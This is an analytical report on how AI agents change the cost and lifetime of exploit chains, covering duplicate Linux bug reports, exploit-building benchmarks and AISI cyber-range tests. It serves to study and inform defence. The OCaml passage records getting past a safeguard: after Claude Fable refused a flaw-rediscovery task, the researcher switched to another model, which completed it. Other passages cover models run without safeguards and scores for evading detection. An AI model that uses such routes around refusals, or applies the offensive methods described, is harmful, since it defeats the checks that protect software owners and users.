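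A third assumption is that 6.9 years applies to a single flaw. RAND measured exploits, some of which combined several flaws, so a single flaw may last somewhat longer. Exploits that combined different kinds of flaws or used rare kinds had, as a group, a mean lifetime of 3.9 years. This is weak support for the idea that chains have shorter lifetimes, because the confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 9.4 years.

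The owner may be able to repair the chain after the first loss by replacing the lost flaw. Without a spare, the repair would take around 52 days at the pace RAND's figures suggest, if the search for a new flaw succeeded. That estimate combines about a month of searching with a median of 22 days of exploit development.

### Duplicate reports since AI agents

In 2017 Ablon and Bogart noted that researchers could often find the same flaws independently, even deeply buried ones, if many of them used the same techniques. AI agents make this overlap much more likely, because thousands of people can now use the same few models to search the same code.

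The clearest evidence comes from Linux. In a comment that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reproduced in April, Willy Tarreau, a longtime maintainer of the kernel (the core of the operating system), said that its security list had received two or three reports a week about two years earlier. Over the following year this rose to about ten a week, and the additional reports were worthless and AI-generated. Since the start of 2026 the list had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Tarreau added that the team now received duplicate reports every day, "something that never happened before", from people using the same or slightly different tools.

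Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May of "enormous duplication", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. New kernel documentation said that several researchers using AI find the same flaws at once, often on the same day. The project told people to report such flaws publicly instead of on its private list. Torvalds's reason was that they are "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list*.

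This is strong evidence that duplicates have become more common, but it does not give a new collision rate. More reports produce more duplicates even when the chance of a duplicate stays the same. If 12.7% of reported flaws had a second discoverer, as in the Harvard data, a list would receive about one duplicate a day at five to ten reports a day, and about one every three weeks at two or three reports a week. Tarreau's remark that duplicates never happened before suggests that the chance itself has also risen on this list. But Tarreau gave no counts, so the new rate could be anywhere from about the 2017 browser rate to far above it.

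Some duplicate reports describe flaws that are already public, so an attacker loses no zero-day to them. Torvalds complained that people spend their time telling reporters that a flaw "was already fixed a week/month ago". The Linux accounts do not separate minor flaws from ones that would be useful in a chain, and Bugcrowd's figures suggest that duplicates are less common among the most severe flaws. Measuring a new rediscovery rate would require counting the serious flaws that two separate parties reported before a fix was public, and comparing them with all the serious flaws reported in the same period.

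Herr and colleagues counted cases where two parties found the same flaw with the same automatic testing tool, arguing that a widely available tool is more likely to be in malicious hands as well. The same reasoning applies when two people run the same public AI model on the same code. Their discoveries are arguably not independent, but that makes no difference to someone who was keeping the flaw secret.

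People also search smaller projects for flaws far more than they used to. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month of 2026, according to Willison. About three quarters of these contained something that needed attention. Craig-Wood did not say how many were duplicates. But if rclone has a secret flaw that nobody was looking for in 2024, many people's agents are now searching the code around it.

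### Finding a flaw from a rumour

A second discoverer sometimes has information to start from. In August 2026 Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, described two incidents involving the same flaw. The flaw was in cohttp, an OCaml library for web software, according to the newsletter tl;dr sec.

The first incident came after Madhavapeddy publicly posted a proposed fix. Within about ten minutes, someone was testing Madhavapeddy's own website for the kind of flaw it fixed, which suggests that automated systems were watching public code for new fixes. Because the fix had already revealed the flaw, this was not a collision. The probes alone do not show that an AI agent was behind them or that they would have worked.

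The second incident is closer to a collision. Madhavapeddy gave AI agents only a rough idea of the flaw, and they found it. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that an attacker could have done the same "well before the public patch was available". Anthropic's safeguards did not prevent the rediscovery. Its model Claude Fable refused the task, so Madhavapeddy switched to another developer's model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which completed it.

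Ablon and Bogart reported in 2017 that experienced exploit developers could already find a flaw from just a hint that it existed in a particular library, which is why many researchers avoided even hypothetical remarks about their work. Agents make this possible for people without that experience, and for anyone who wants to follow up every hint that appears online. How often this works is unknown. Madhavapeddy's is a single case, and someone who knows the project well and knows that a flaw exists can tell more easily than an outsider when an agent is on the right track.

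Even a vague leak can now threaten the owner of a chain. A message about an upcoming security release, or a maintainer's sudden interest in one file, may be enough for others to find a flaw before its fix comes out. Keeping fixes secret until users can install them may also become less effective.

### What more collisions would do to a chain

By this formula, if AI doubled the risk of discovery for every flaw, the average four-flaw chain would lose its first part after about 10 months instead of 21, and after about 4 months if the risk rose fivefold. These multiples are illustrations, since the Linux reports do not show how much AI raises the risk.

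The risk of rediscovery should rise most for flaws that popular models can find, and less for those they miss. An attacker who uses a public model is likely to find the same flaws as everyone else. Someone with a better private model, or with methods that the models have not learned, could still hold flaws that last for years.

Agents may also speed up repairs to the chain, which could cancel much of the loss. The table shows roughly how much of the time a four-flaw chain would work if losing any one flaw disabled it immediately and the owner always found a replacement.

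| Risk of discovery | Average time between losses | Working time with 52-day repairs | Working time with 10-day repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in RAND's data | 21 months | 92% | 98% |
| Twice as high | 10 months | 86% | 97% |
| Five times as high | 4 months | 71% | 93% |

An attacker who could replace a lost flaw in 10 days could face five times the risk of losing one and still do as well as an attacker who needed 52 days. This works only while other suitable flaws remain to be found, and the faster attacker would have to pay for three replacements a year instead of about one every 21 months.

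## What exploits cost AI agents in controlled tests

In 2026, AI developers, universities and security companies tested whether AI agents can build working exploits, and some recorded the cost. The published figures range from about $3 to $20,000 per result, mainly because the tests counted different things. Three tests allow a fairer estimate for an agent that starts from a known flaw and faces the target's standard defences, with failed runs included in the cost. They give roughly $1,400 to $2,000 in AI charges per exploit, and each exploit gets past only one layer. OpenAI's agents have also built a complete browser exploit chain from new flaws, but the company has not published the cost.

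Most of the results come from two models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave access only to selected partners. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In the main tests, the models ran without the safeguards that stop ordinary users from doing this kind of work. The costs include computing but not salaries.

### The first cost figures

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared the model with its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Both tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced 181. The target was a program that imitated the browser's web-page process but lacked its sandbox and other extra defences. Against a real browser, an attacker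 would need at least one more exploit to escape the sandbox.

The 181 exploits used only four distinct flaws, according to *Firefox 147*, a summary of the test results in Anthropic's technical report on Mythos Preview. With the two easiest flaws left out, the model gained full control of the process in 4.4% of attempts. Anthropic gave no cost for this test.

Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on the source code of OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and told each agent to look for a vulnerability in a different file. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over the network. The runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

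The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have bought that run alone. Before the search, there was no way to know which run would succeed, so the searcher had to pay for all of them:

expected cost of one success = cost of one run ÷ share of runs that succeed

At $20 a run and one success in a thousand, the expected cost is $20,000, or 400 times the cost of the successful run. This estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single success. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, which gives an expected cost between $3,600 and $800,000. An attacker willing to accept any of the other findings would pay much less, perhaps $500 each if there were 40, though Carlini and colleagues do not say how many were useful for an attack. The 27-year-old flaw only crashes a machine, so the money paid for a search and a proof of concept,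 but not an exploit.

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote an exploit combining several Linux kernel flaws in under a day, for under $2,000. They had given the model a list of 100 known flaws in the kernel, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. For each one, it tried to write an exploit that gives an ordinary user's account full control of the machine, a step called *privilege escalation*. More than half of the attempts succeeded.

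Like the $50 figure, that price leaves out the failed attempts. If each of the 40 attempts had cost $2,000, each success would have cost up to $4,000. The model also had an easier task than an attacker looking for new flaws, because it started from each flaw's public identifier and the change that fixed it. In a few cases it also used other people's published exploit walkthroughs. The kernel's defences were on, but the exploit needed a special permission that most hardened machines disable. The attacker would also need an account on the machine.

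Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over the network, but could not exploit any of them after several thousand scans. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's layered defences. Mythos Preview did take over FreeBSD, an operating system related to OpenBSD, across the network using a flaw it had found itself. Several defences that usually block such an attack did not cover the flawed code.

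Crashes were also far more common than exploits. In a broader test of open-source software, Mythos Preview made one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points. It caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds and took control of a program ten times. This ratio of about one takeover for every 60 crashes is near the low end of the range human researchers reported to RAND in 2017.

### From a security patch to an exploit

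Two months later, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how quickly Anthropic's models could turn a newly published fix into an exploit. The tests used 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine and 21 for the Windows kernel.

For Firefox, each agent received the source code change, the name of the component, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix. It had no internet access. The researchers also removed Mozilla's test for the fix, because such tests can show how to trigger the flaw. The engine ran outside the browser, so the agents did not have to escape the browser's sandbox.

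The agents first had to crash the old version without crashing the new one. They had three trials per flaw, each limited to three million tokens, or word fragments. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of the 18 flaws, the first after about 12 minutes. The agents then had three more trials to turn each crash into an exploit that could read a secret file. Mythos Preview succeeded for eight flaws, finishing the first exploit in just under an hour and the last after about 12 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, a publicly available model, produced 11 crashes and two exploits.

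These times understate how long the work typically took, because Xiao and colleagues used the fastest successful trial for each flaw. They also ran 50 trials per flaw to measure consistency. Mythos Preview caused a crash in all 50 trials for seven of the flaws, while Opus 4.8 did so for one. A more consistent model needs fewer repeat runs, so it can be cheaper overall even if each run costs more. Xiao and colleagues don't give a dollar figure for the Firefox work.

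Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish its source code. For each flaw, the agents had the compiled kernel from before and after the fix, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a list of the functions that had changed and Microsoft's short public notice. Microsoft disclosed all 21 flaws after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised exploits for them. The agents worked on a real copy of Windows Server. The researchers set it to crash as soon as an agent triggered a memory error. To succeed, an agent had to get past the kernel's built-in protections and go from a low-privilege account to full control.

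Mythos Preview crashed Windows with 18 of the 21 flaws, for about $2,200 in total. It was the only model to turn any of them into full privilege escalations, producing eight for $15,700, or about $2,000 each. The slowest escalation took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

The $15,700 probably includes the failed trials, though Xiao and colleagues do not say so outright. Divided among 63 trials, three for each of 21 flaws, it comes to about $250 a trial. That is close to the roughly $204 a run that the same model cost in another test, described below, which counted failures. If the $2,200 for the crashes was a separate expense, the cost per escalation rises to about $2,240.

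Xiao and colleagues call these results full exploit chains because each exploit goes through several steps inside the kernel. But each one starts from a single assigned flaw and assumes the attacker can already run programs on the machine. In an attack that begins with a web page, the kernel exploit would be only the last layer. They also note that a real campaign would have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, none of which they priced.

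The results also cast doubt on forecasts of which flaws attackers will bother to exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of them. It built a full escalation from one rated unlikely.

### Old and new flaws in Chrome's engine

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome and several other browsers. The tests kept V8's own sandbox on, which confines an attacker to part of the engine's memory, but ran V8 outside the browser, without Chrome's outer sandbox. The agents received the source code, a short description of each flaw and its fix, but no example that triggered the flaw.

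Each model had three runs per flaw, of up to 300 steps each. A flaw counted as exploited if at least one run got V8 to execute code of the agent's choice. The exploit had to work three times in a row with different memory layouts, which ruled out lucky hits. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws. It exploited 16 when Lee and Brumley repeated the test with automatic prompts that told the model to keep going or to wrap up. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that it exploited 21 different flaws across both versions of the test.

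The average run cost $204, including failures. Three runs on each of 41 flaws therefore cost about $25,000, or $1,400 for each of the 18 flaws exploited. The repeat with prompts cost another $37,000 and produced exploits for only three more flaws, at about $12,000 each. The average cost is low largely because the model could exploit some flaws fairly easily, so an attacker who needs one particular flaw might pay far more or get no exploit.

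In the standard set-up, none of the eight publicly available models exploited a flaw. GPT-5.5 did so once with OpenAI's own coding tool, in a run that cost $17.80. All 123 runs with that tool cost about $1,230, at an average of $10 each, so the one exploit cost about 70 times as much when the failed runs are included.

Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit for each of these flaws against the version of V8 in use. Mythos Preview's computing costs were $1,400 per success, about a seventh of that reward. Lee and Brumley did not test whether the exploits would work against an unknown version of V8 or on a busy machine, and their figure leaves out the cost of making an exploit reliable enough to use in an attack.

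Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the same 41 flaws, with up to five attempts at each. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warned that this score may be too high because the model's training data probably included old V8 flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled and exploited another old flaw still present in that version of V8.

OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, scored 5.5%, or 11.5% with looser limits on its runs. Astra also found two zero-days during the test and used them in its exploits.

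The fall from 100% to 39% overstates how much Astra had relied on memory. In the first test, Astra got full credit if any of five attempts succeeded. The second score must average several attempts or include partial credit, because 39% of 20 flaws is 7.8. The new test also included official releases of Chrome, which have more defences than V8 alone, and OpenAI says that some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit under its rules. The new score is still the better guide to what Astra can do with a recent flaw. OpenAI published no dollar costs for either test.

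### What failures and defences add to the cost

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the largest test, covered 898 known flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. Each agent got the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, but not the fix. It had one attempt of up to two hours per flaw, with the main defences off. Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws and GPT-5.5 exploited 120.

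For every model except Mythos Preview, Wang and colleagues published the average cost of a successful run and the average cost of all runs. Multiplying the average for all runs by 898 and dividing by the number of exploits gives the full cost per exploit.

| Model | Exploits | Average cost of a successful run | Full cost per exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $423 |
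| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $8.56 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $1,435 |

GLM-5.1 has the lowest cost per successful run and GPT-5.5 the highest. Including the cost of failed runs reverses their positions. Weak models succeed only on the easiest flaws, which take little computing, and the cost per successful run leaves out their many failures. Some failures may have been unavoidable, because nobody knows whether all 898 flaws can be exploited.

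An attacker might pay somewhat less per takeover than the table suggests. Wang and colleagues counted only exploits of the assigned flaw, but GPT-5.5 took control another way in 90 other tasks, usually through a different flaw nearby. Either kind of takeover would serve an attacker, and counting all 210 lowers the cost to about $148 each.

Defences push the cost up again. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with standard defences turned on, Mythos Preview still succeeded in 45 of 157 and GPT-5.5 in 21 of 120. Dividing GPT-5.5's original spending by 21 gives almost $1,500 per exploit, excluding the repeat runs. That is nearly six times the cost without defences, and close to the $1,400 for V8 and the $2,000 for Windows. These figures agree partly by coincidence, because the models, targets and starting information all differed. But their agreement makes costs of a few dollars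 implausible for well-defended software, at least with the models of spring 2026.

With the safeguards OpenAI applies to ordinary customers, filters blocked 88% of GPT-5.5's attempts before the model took any action, and the rest never got past initial exploration. The costs in the table therefore apply to someone with special access or an equally capable model without such filters.

By September, OpenAI reported success rates of 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. A version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards reached 30.4%. In May, Mythos Preview's success rate was 17.5%, or 157 exploits. Part of the rise may come from changes to the test, because OpenAI used a revised set of 869 flaws and removed the time limit for its own models.

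### New flaws and a complete browser chain

An attacker who needs zero-days must also pay to find them, a cost that tests on known flaws don't measure. OpenAI tested the whole process by asking Astra to break into a widely used browser through flaws that nobody had reported. Astra had the source code, internet access and common research tools, and could run up to 64 agents at once. Human experts monitored the test for safety and checked the results, but gave no hints.

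Astra had a working chain after 29 hours, but the experts then noticed that this build of the browser lacked some of the defences in the public version. Astra took 12 more hours to adapt the chain to that version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the finished chain escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. In a separate test, Astra built a privilege escalation exploit for a hardened operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI's two accounts differ on whether that exploit used one new flaw or several.

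This is the strongest result so far for a complete chain, but its cost is unclear. With up to 64 agents at work, 41 hours could mean as many as 2,600 agent-hours. OpenAI did not disclose its AI charges or how many attempts it made, so the success rate can't be calculated either. The only public price for comparable work is still the roughly $40,000 in AI charges for XBOW's Chrome chain, which people helped to build. OpenAI also did not report joining the browser chain to the operating-system exploit, which an attacker would have to do to control the whole machine.

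The security company Irregular tested Astra on a wider range of targets in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The test set, FrontierCyber, has 226 tasks on current software and hardware. Each task specifies a goal but no starting flaw or route, and the model may find a new flaw or exploit a known one. Astra solved 86 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
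| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (7 tasks) | 0% | 0% |

Irregular had set these levels by predicting the tasks' difficulty. Astra did better on the hard tasks than on the medium ones, so the predictions were a poor guide to what is difficult for a model. Astra's failure on all seven elite tasks is also weak evidence of a limit, because a model that could solve a third of such tasks would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

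Astra's successes included finding new flaws in a widely used database system and an up-to-date phone. Irregular turned off the sandbox for one browser task, so that exploit would not have been enough against an ordinary installation. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its agents had no internet access, while OpenAI let a large team of agents work on one target for 41 hours. These different conditions may explain why OpenAI's browser chain seems to conflict with Irregular's results.

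Irregular estimated that a successful solution would cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol if both models had the same price per token. It did not publish dollar amounts. The estimate appears to cover only successful runs. Astra also failed less often, so the estimate probably understates its advantage.

### Simulated thefts from smart contracts

For most software, it is hard to say how much an attacker could earn from an exploit. Smart contracts are an exception because these programs run on a blockchain and hold cryptocurrency that attackers can steal directly. Anthropic and its research partners built SCONE-bench from 405 contracts that real attackers stole from between 2020 and 2025. AI agents attack copies of the contracts in a simulation, and the researchers convert the stolen amounts into dollars.

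Cheng and colleagues later ran an updated version with 12 contracts that attackers had robbed in 2026, after the models' training data ended. With eight tries at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12, taking a simulated total of $35 million. The next-best model took about $20 million.

These sums are not what an attacker could expect to earn. Real thieves had already robbed all 12 contracts, so the agents spent no effort on contracts that were secure or empty. The total also depends heavily on how much money a few contracts held. The $35 million counts the best of eight tries, with no figure for what the tries cost.

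An earlier experiment by Anthropic's researchers gives a better comparison of revenue and cost. Two models searched 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new flaws, and the resulting exploits were worth $3,694 in the simulation. GPT-5's search cost $3,476 in AI charges, including the contracts where it found nothing. That leaves a profit of $218 before labour costs.

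The search cost about $1.22 per contract but $1,738 per flaw found, because few contracts had a flaw that the model could find. These attacks become more profitable if models get cheaper, find more flaws or search contracts that hold more money. The figures do not apply to phones or browsers, because a smart contract has no series of sandboxes to break through.

### Exploits for a few dollars

The lowest figures come from companies that sell security products. Quantro Security reported in July that AI agents could build an exploit for a known flaw at a median computing cost of $2.83 and in a median time of 11 minutes. *The $3 Exploit* (Callahan, 2026) reports that the company tested its agents on 3,029 published flaws from April to June and got verified results for 2,183 (72%).

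Quantro required that each exploit produce a predetermined signal on the vulnerable version but not on the fixed one, and that a harmless input not produce it. A second company, Loginsoft, independently verified the method and 998 of the results, a little under half.

But the sample favours cheap results, because it consists mostly of open-source programs that are easy to set up on a test machine, and many of them have no sandbox or other layers to get past. A median also doesn't show how much the hardest cases cost. Callahan calls the results verified proofs of concept as well as exploits, and notes that $2.83 is not the cost of a real attack. The figure is believable for turning a published flaw in a simple program into a working demonstration, but it can't be compared with the cost of an exploit for V8 or the Windows kernel, let alone a chain.

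*The falling cost of a hack*, published by Xint, a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, reports an even steeper fall in cost. Seven publicly available models searched for the same critical flaw in V8. An early attempt took 25 hours, cost $350 and found nothing. In July, a model found the flaw for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24.

Xint's figures cover only finding the flaw. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against confusing that skill with exploit development, and the other tests show how different the costs of the two can be. The $4.24 is also the price of a successful search for a flaw Xint already knew was there. Someone searching V8 for an unknown flaw would have to pay for the runs that found nothing and for checking false alarms. The tenfold fall between July and September suggests that newer models search more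 cheaply, but a single flaw is too little evidence to show how fast search costs are falling in general.

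## Tests of AI agents against whole simulated networks

An exploit gets an attacker past one barrier, but stealing a company's data usually means getting through a whole network. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can do this on simulated networks called *cyber ranges*. In early 2026, the best model got about halfway through AISI's simulation of a weakly defended company network. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken through a better protected one in all 12 of its runs, at a median cost of $168. No security team was defending that network, and a set-up error gave the models access to some internal systems from the start. The $168 therefore covers moving through the network, but not getting in from outside or avoiding defenders.

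### Why attacking a network is a different task

In most of the exploit tests, an agent received a known flaw and had to exploit it. On a network, the agent has to work out which machines exist and which of them lead towards its goal. Some leads fail only after hours of work. The agent then has to recognise the failure and return to an earlier option, which is hard if it has lost track of what it already tried.

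Attackers can take many steps across a network without exploiting a software flaw. Someone may have reused a password or given an account more rights than it needs, and an attacker who finds such a mistake doesn't have to buy or develop an exploit for that step. In the summer of 2026, models from four AI companies reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed login details. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also found no new kinds of weakness behind the AI-assisted attacks it described in November, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026).

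A model can be good at individual hacking skills and still fail to combine them. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges that test a single skill, but it completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

### The Last Ones

That simulation, called The Last Ones, has about twenty machines in four separate parts of a network, according to Resilient Cyber's *The AI Cyber Capability Curve*. The agent has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and left a route through the network for the agent to find.

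*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens. That much text doesn't fit in a model's context window, so the agent's software condenses the record of its earlier work during the run.

AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack. That labour would cost roughly $2,000 at about $100 an hour, based on the salary and overheads that Ablon and Bogart assumed for an exploit developer.

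In early 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps at a cost of roughly £65 per attempt, but it never completed all 32. The £65 was not yet the cost of a successful theft, because an attacker who wants the database gets little from half an attack.

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished 6 of 10 attempts in May. If all the steps were equally hard, success rates of about 96% per step for the first version and 98% for the second would be enough to explain the difference in completion rates.

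With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be luck. But the newer version also solved AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an industrial control system, and no model had solved it before, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The first version of Mythos Preview had got stuck in the range's ordinary computer network rather than in the industrial equipment.

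Larger token budgets also helped. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to get further with a higher limit. Older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early in their runs. When a recent model fails a range, it may only have run out of tokens.

AISI has revised its estimates of the pace of improvement several times. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, found that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling roughly every eight months. In February 2026 AISI put the doubling time at 4.7 months for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. These estimates come from short, narrow tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so they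 don't directly forecast results on whole simulated networks.

### How AISI built Zero Energy

The Last Ones had no active defenders and few of the security tools that companies normally use. AISI therefore built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design.

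The builders planned the network around likely threats and followed many standard defensive practices. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network had stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route. Any way through was therefore one the builders had left by accident, as happens in real companies.

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the models had no login details, internet access or human help, and ran without the safeguards that restrict this kind of work in public use. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release.

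### The Zero Energy results

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, but that was the best of 12 runs, so $168 is a better guide to the attack's cost. Many of the low cost figures for single exploits leave out failed runs, but GPT-6.2 Astra had none here. For both Astra models, the medians work out at $10 to $11 per hour, so the newer model was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner.

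GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but its true success rate could be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence. A larger uncertainty is that every run attacked the same network, Zero Energy. The runs show that the model can break through that network consistently, but they can't be used to estimate the share of real company networks it could break through.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, even though it does almost as well as GPT-6 Astra on some smaller tasks. In Irregular's tests on individual network attack challenges, Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Small differences like this can compound into a large one over a long attack. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

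According to AISI, both Astra models did original security research during the attack, forming and testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its ranges before. This behaviour makes it harder to attribute the result to replaying known techniques, which could have explained success on a range with a planted route.

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models, the company's highest level of cyber risk. OpenAI's *Responding next frontier critical cyber capabilities* sets out two ways for a model to reach this level. It can build working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. Zero Energy is evidence of the second ability.

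AISI has also tested two models from other developers on three new ranges with stronger security than its early ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this open-weight model from Moonshot AI matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, but neither completed AISI's hardest range.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that people spent five months building Zero Energy, so the news coverage that compared this with the model's five hours doesn't show how long human attackers would take. The costs can be compared roughly. At the labour rate of about $100 an hour, the model's $168 would pay for less than two hours of an exploit developer's time, so a person would have to get through the network that quickly to match the model's cost. The $168 excludes pay for anyone who sets up and supervises the agent, but even a full day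 of supervision would bring the total to only about $1,000.

### What a cyber range leaves out

The set-up error matters most for estimating the cost of a complete attack, because it gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They effectively started as intruders who already had a foothold. A real attacker would first have to get that foothold, perhaps with an exploit for an edge device or a stolen password. AISI plans to separate the two tasks in the next version of the range, with one test starting outside the network and another inside.

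Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no security team watching for intruders and responding to them. Without such a team, an agent can fail many times and lose only time and tokens. On a live network, each failure might set off an alert, and a defender could then isolate the machine the agent was using. The results therefore don't show whether the models could stay hidden, keep their access or do real damage.

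Irregular separately tested how well the models avoid detection, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, barely above GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Active defenders may therefore remove much of the advantage that the newer model showed on Zero Energy, although GPT-6.2 Astra may be better at hiding than its predecessor.

The simulated network was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A real company has more machines for an agent to search, which could make an attack slower and more expensive. But it also has more places where someone may have made a mistake, and employees an attacker can deceive, which could make an attack easier. It is unclear which effect is larger.

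An ordinary customer should not expect the same results for $168, because the test lacked the released model's safeguards. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter limits on high-risk security work and extra vetting for people who want fewer restrictions.

AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", because better instructions or larger budgets could bring out more ability. This is a fair description of what the models can do on an undefended network, but it doesn't apply to their success rate against real companies, which could be lower because of defenders or higher because many companies protect their networks less well.

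### The National Cyber Security Centre's response

The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published the same day as AISI's results, argued that AI progress changes the risk calculation for every organisation. It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC thinks any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date and that organisations may need to reconsider risks they had accepted as manageable.

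The NCSC also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation today. It called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that fall short of the official security standards Cyber Essentials and the Cyber Assessment Framework. This estimate is cautious, given that Zero Energy followed many good practices and both Astra models still compromised it in every attempt. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities during 2027.

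Its advice starts with systems connected to the internet. Organisations should disconnect whatever doesn't need to be online and put many of the remaining systems behind identity checks or a private network. They should patch exposed systems within hours rather than days and monitor them continuously. The second priority is to replace or remove old internet-facing equipment that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and until then to assume that an intruder may already control it. The third is to strengthen the rest of the network with measures such as more secure logins, tested backups and practice in responding to attacks.

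The NCSC acknowledges that none of this advice is new. Its first priority concerns keeping attackers out, which Zero Energy did not test because the models started with a foothold in the network. But putting this first makes sense if an agent can cross a fairly well-protected network for a few hundred dollars once it is inside, because keeping it out then matters more.

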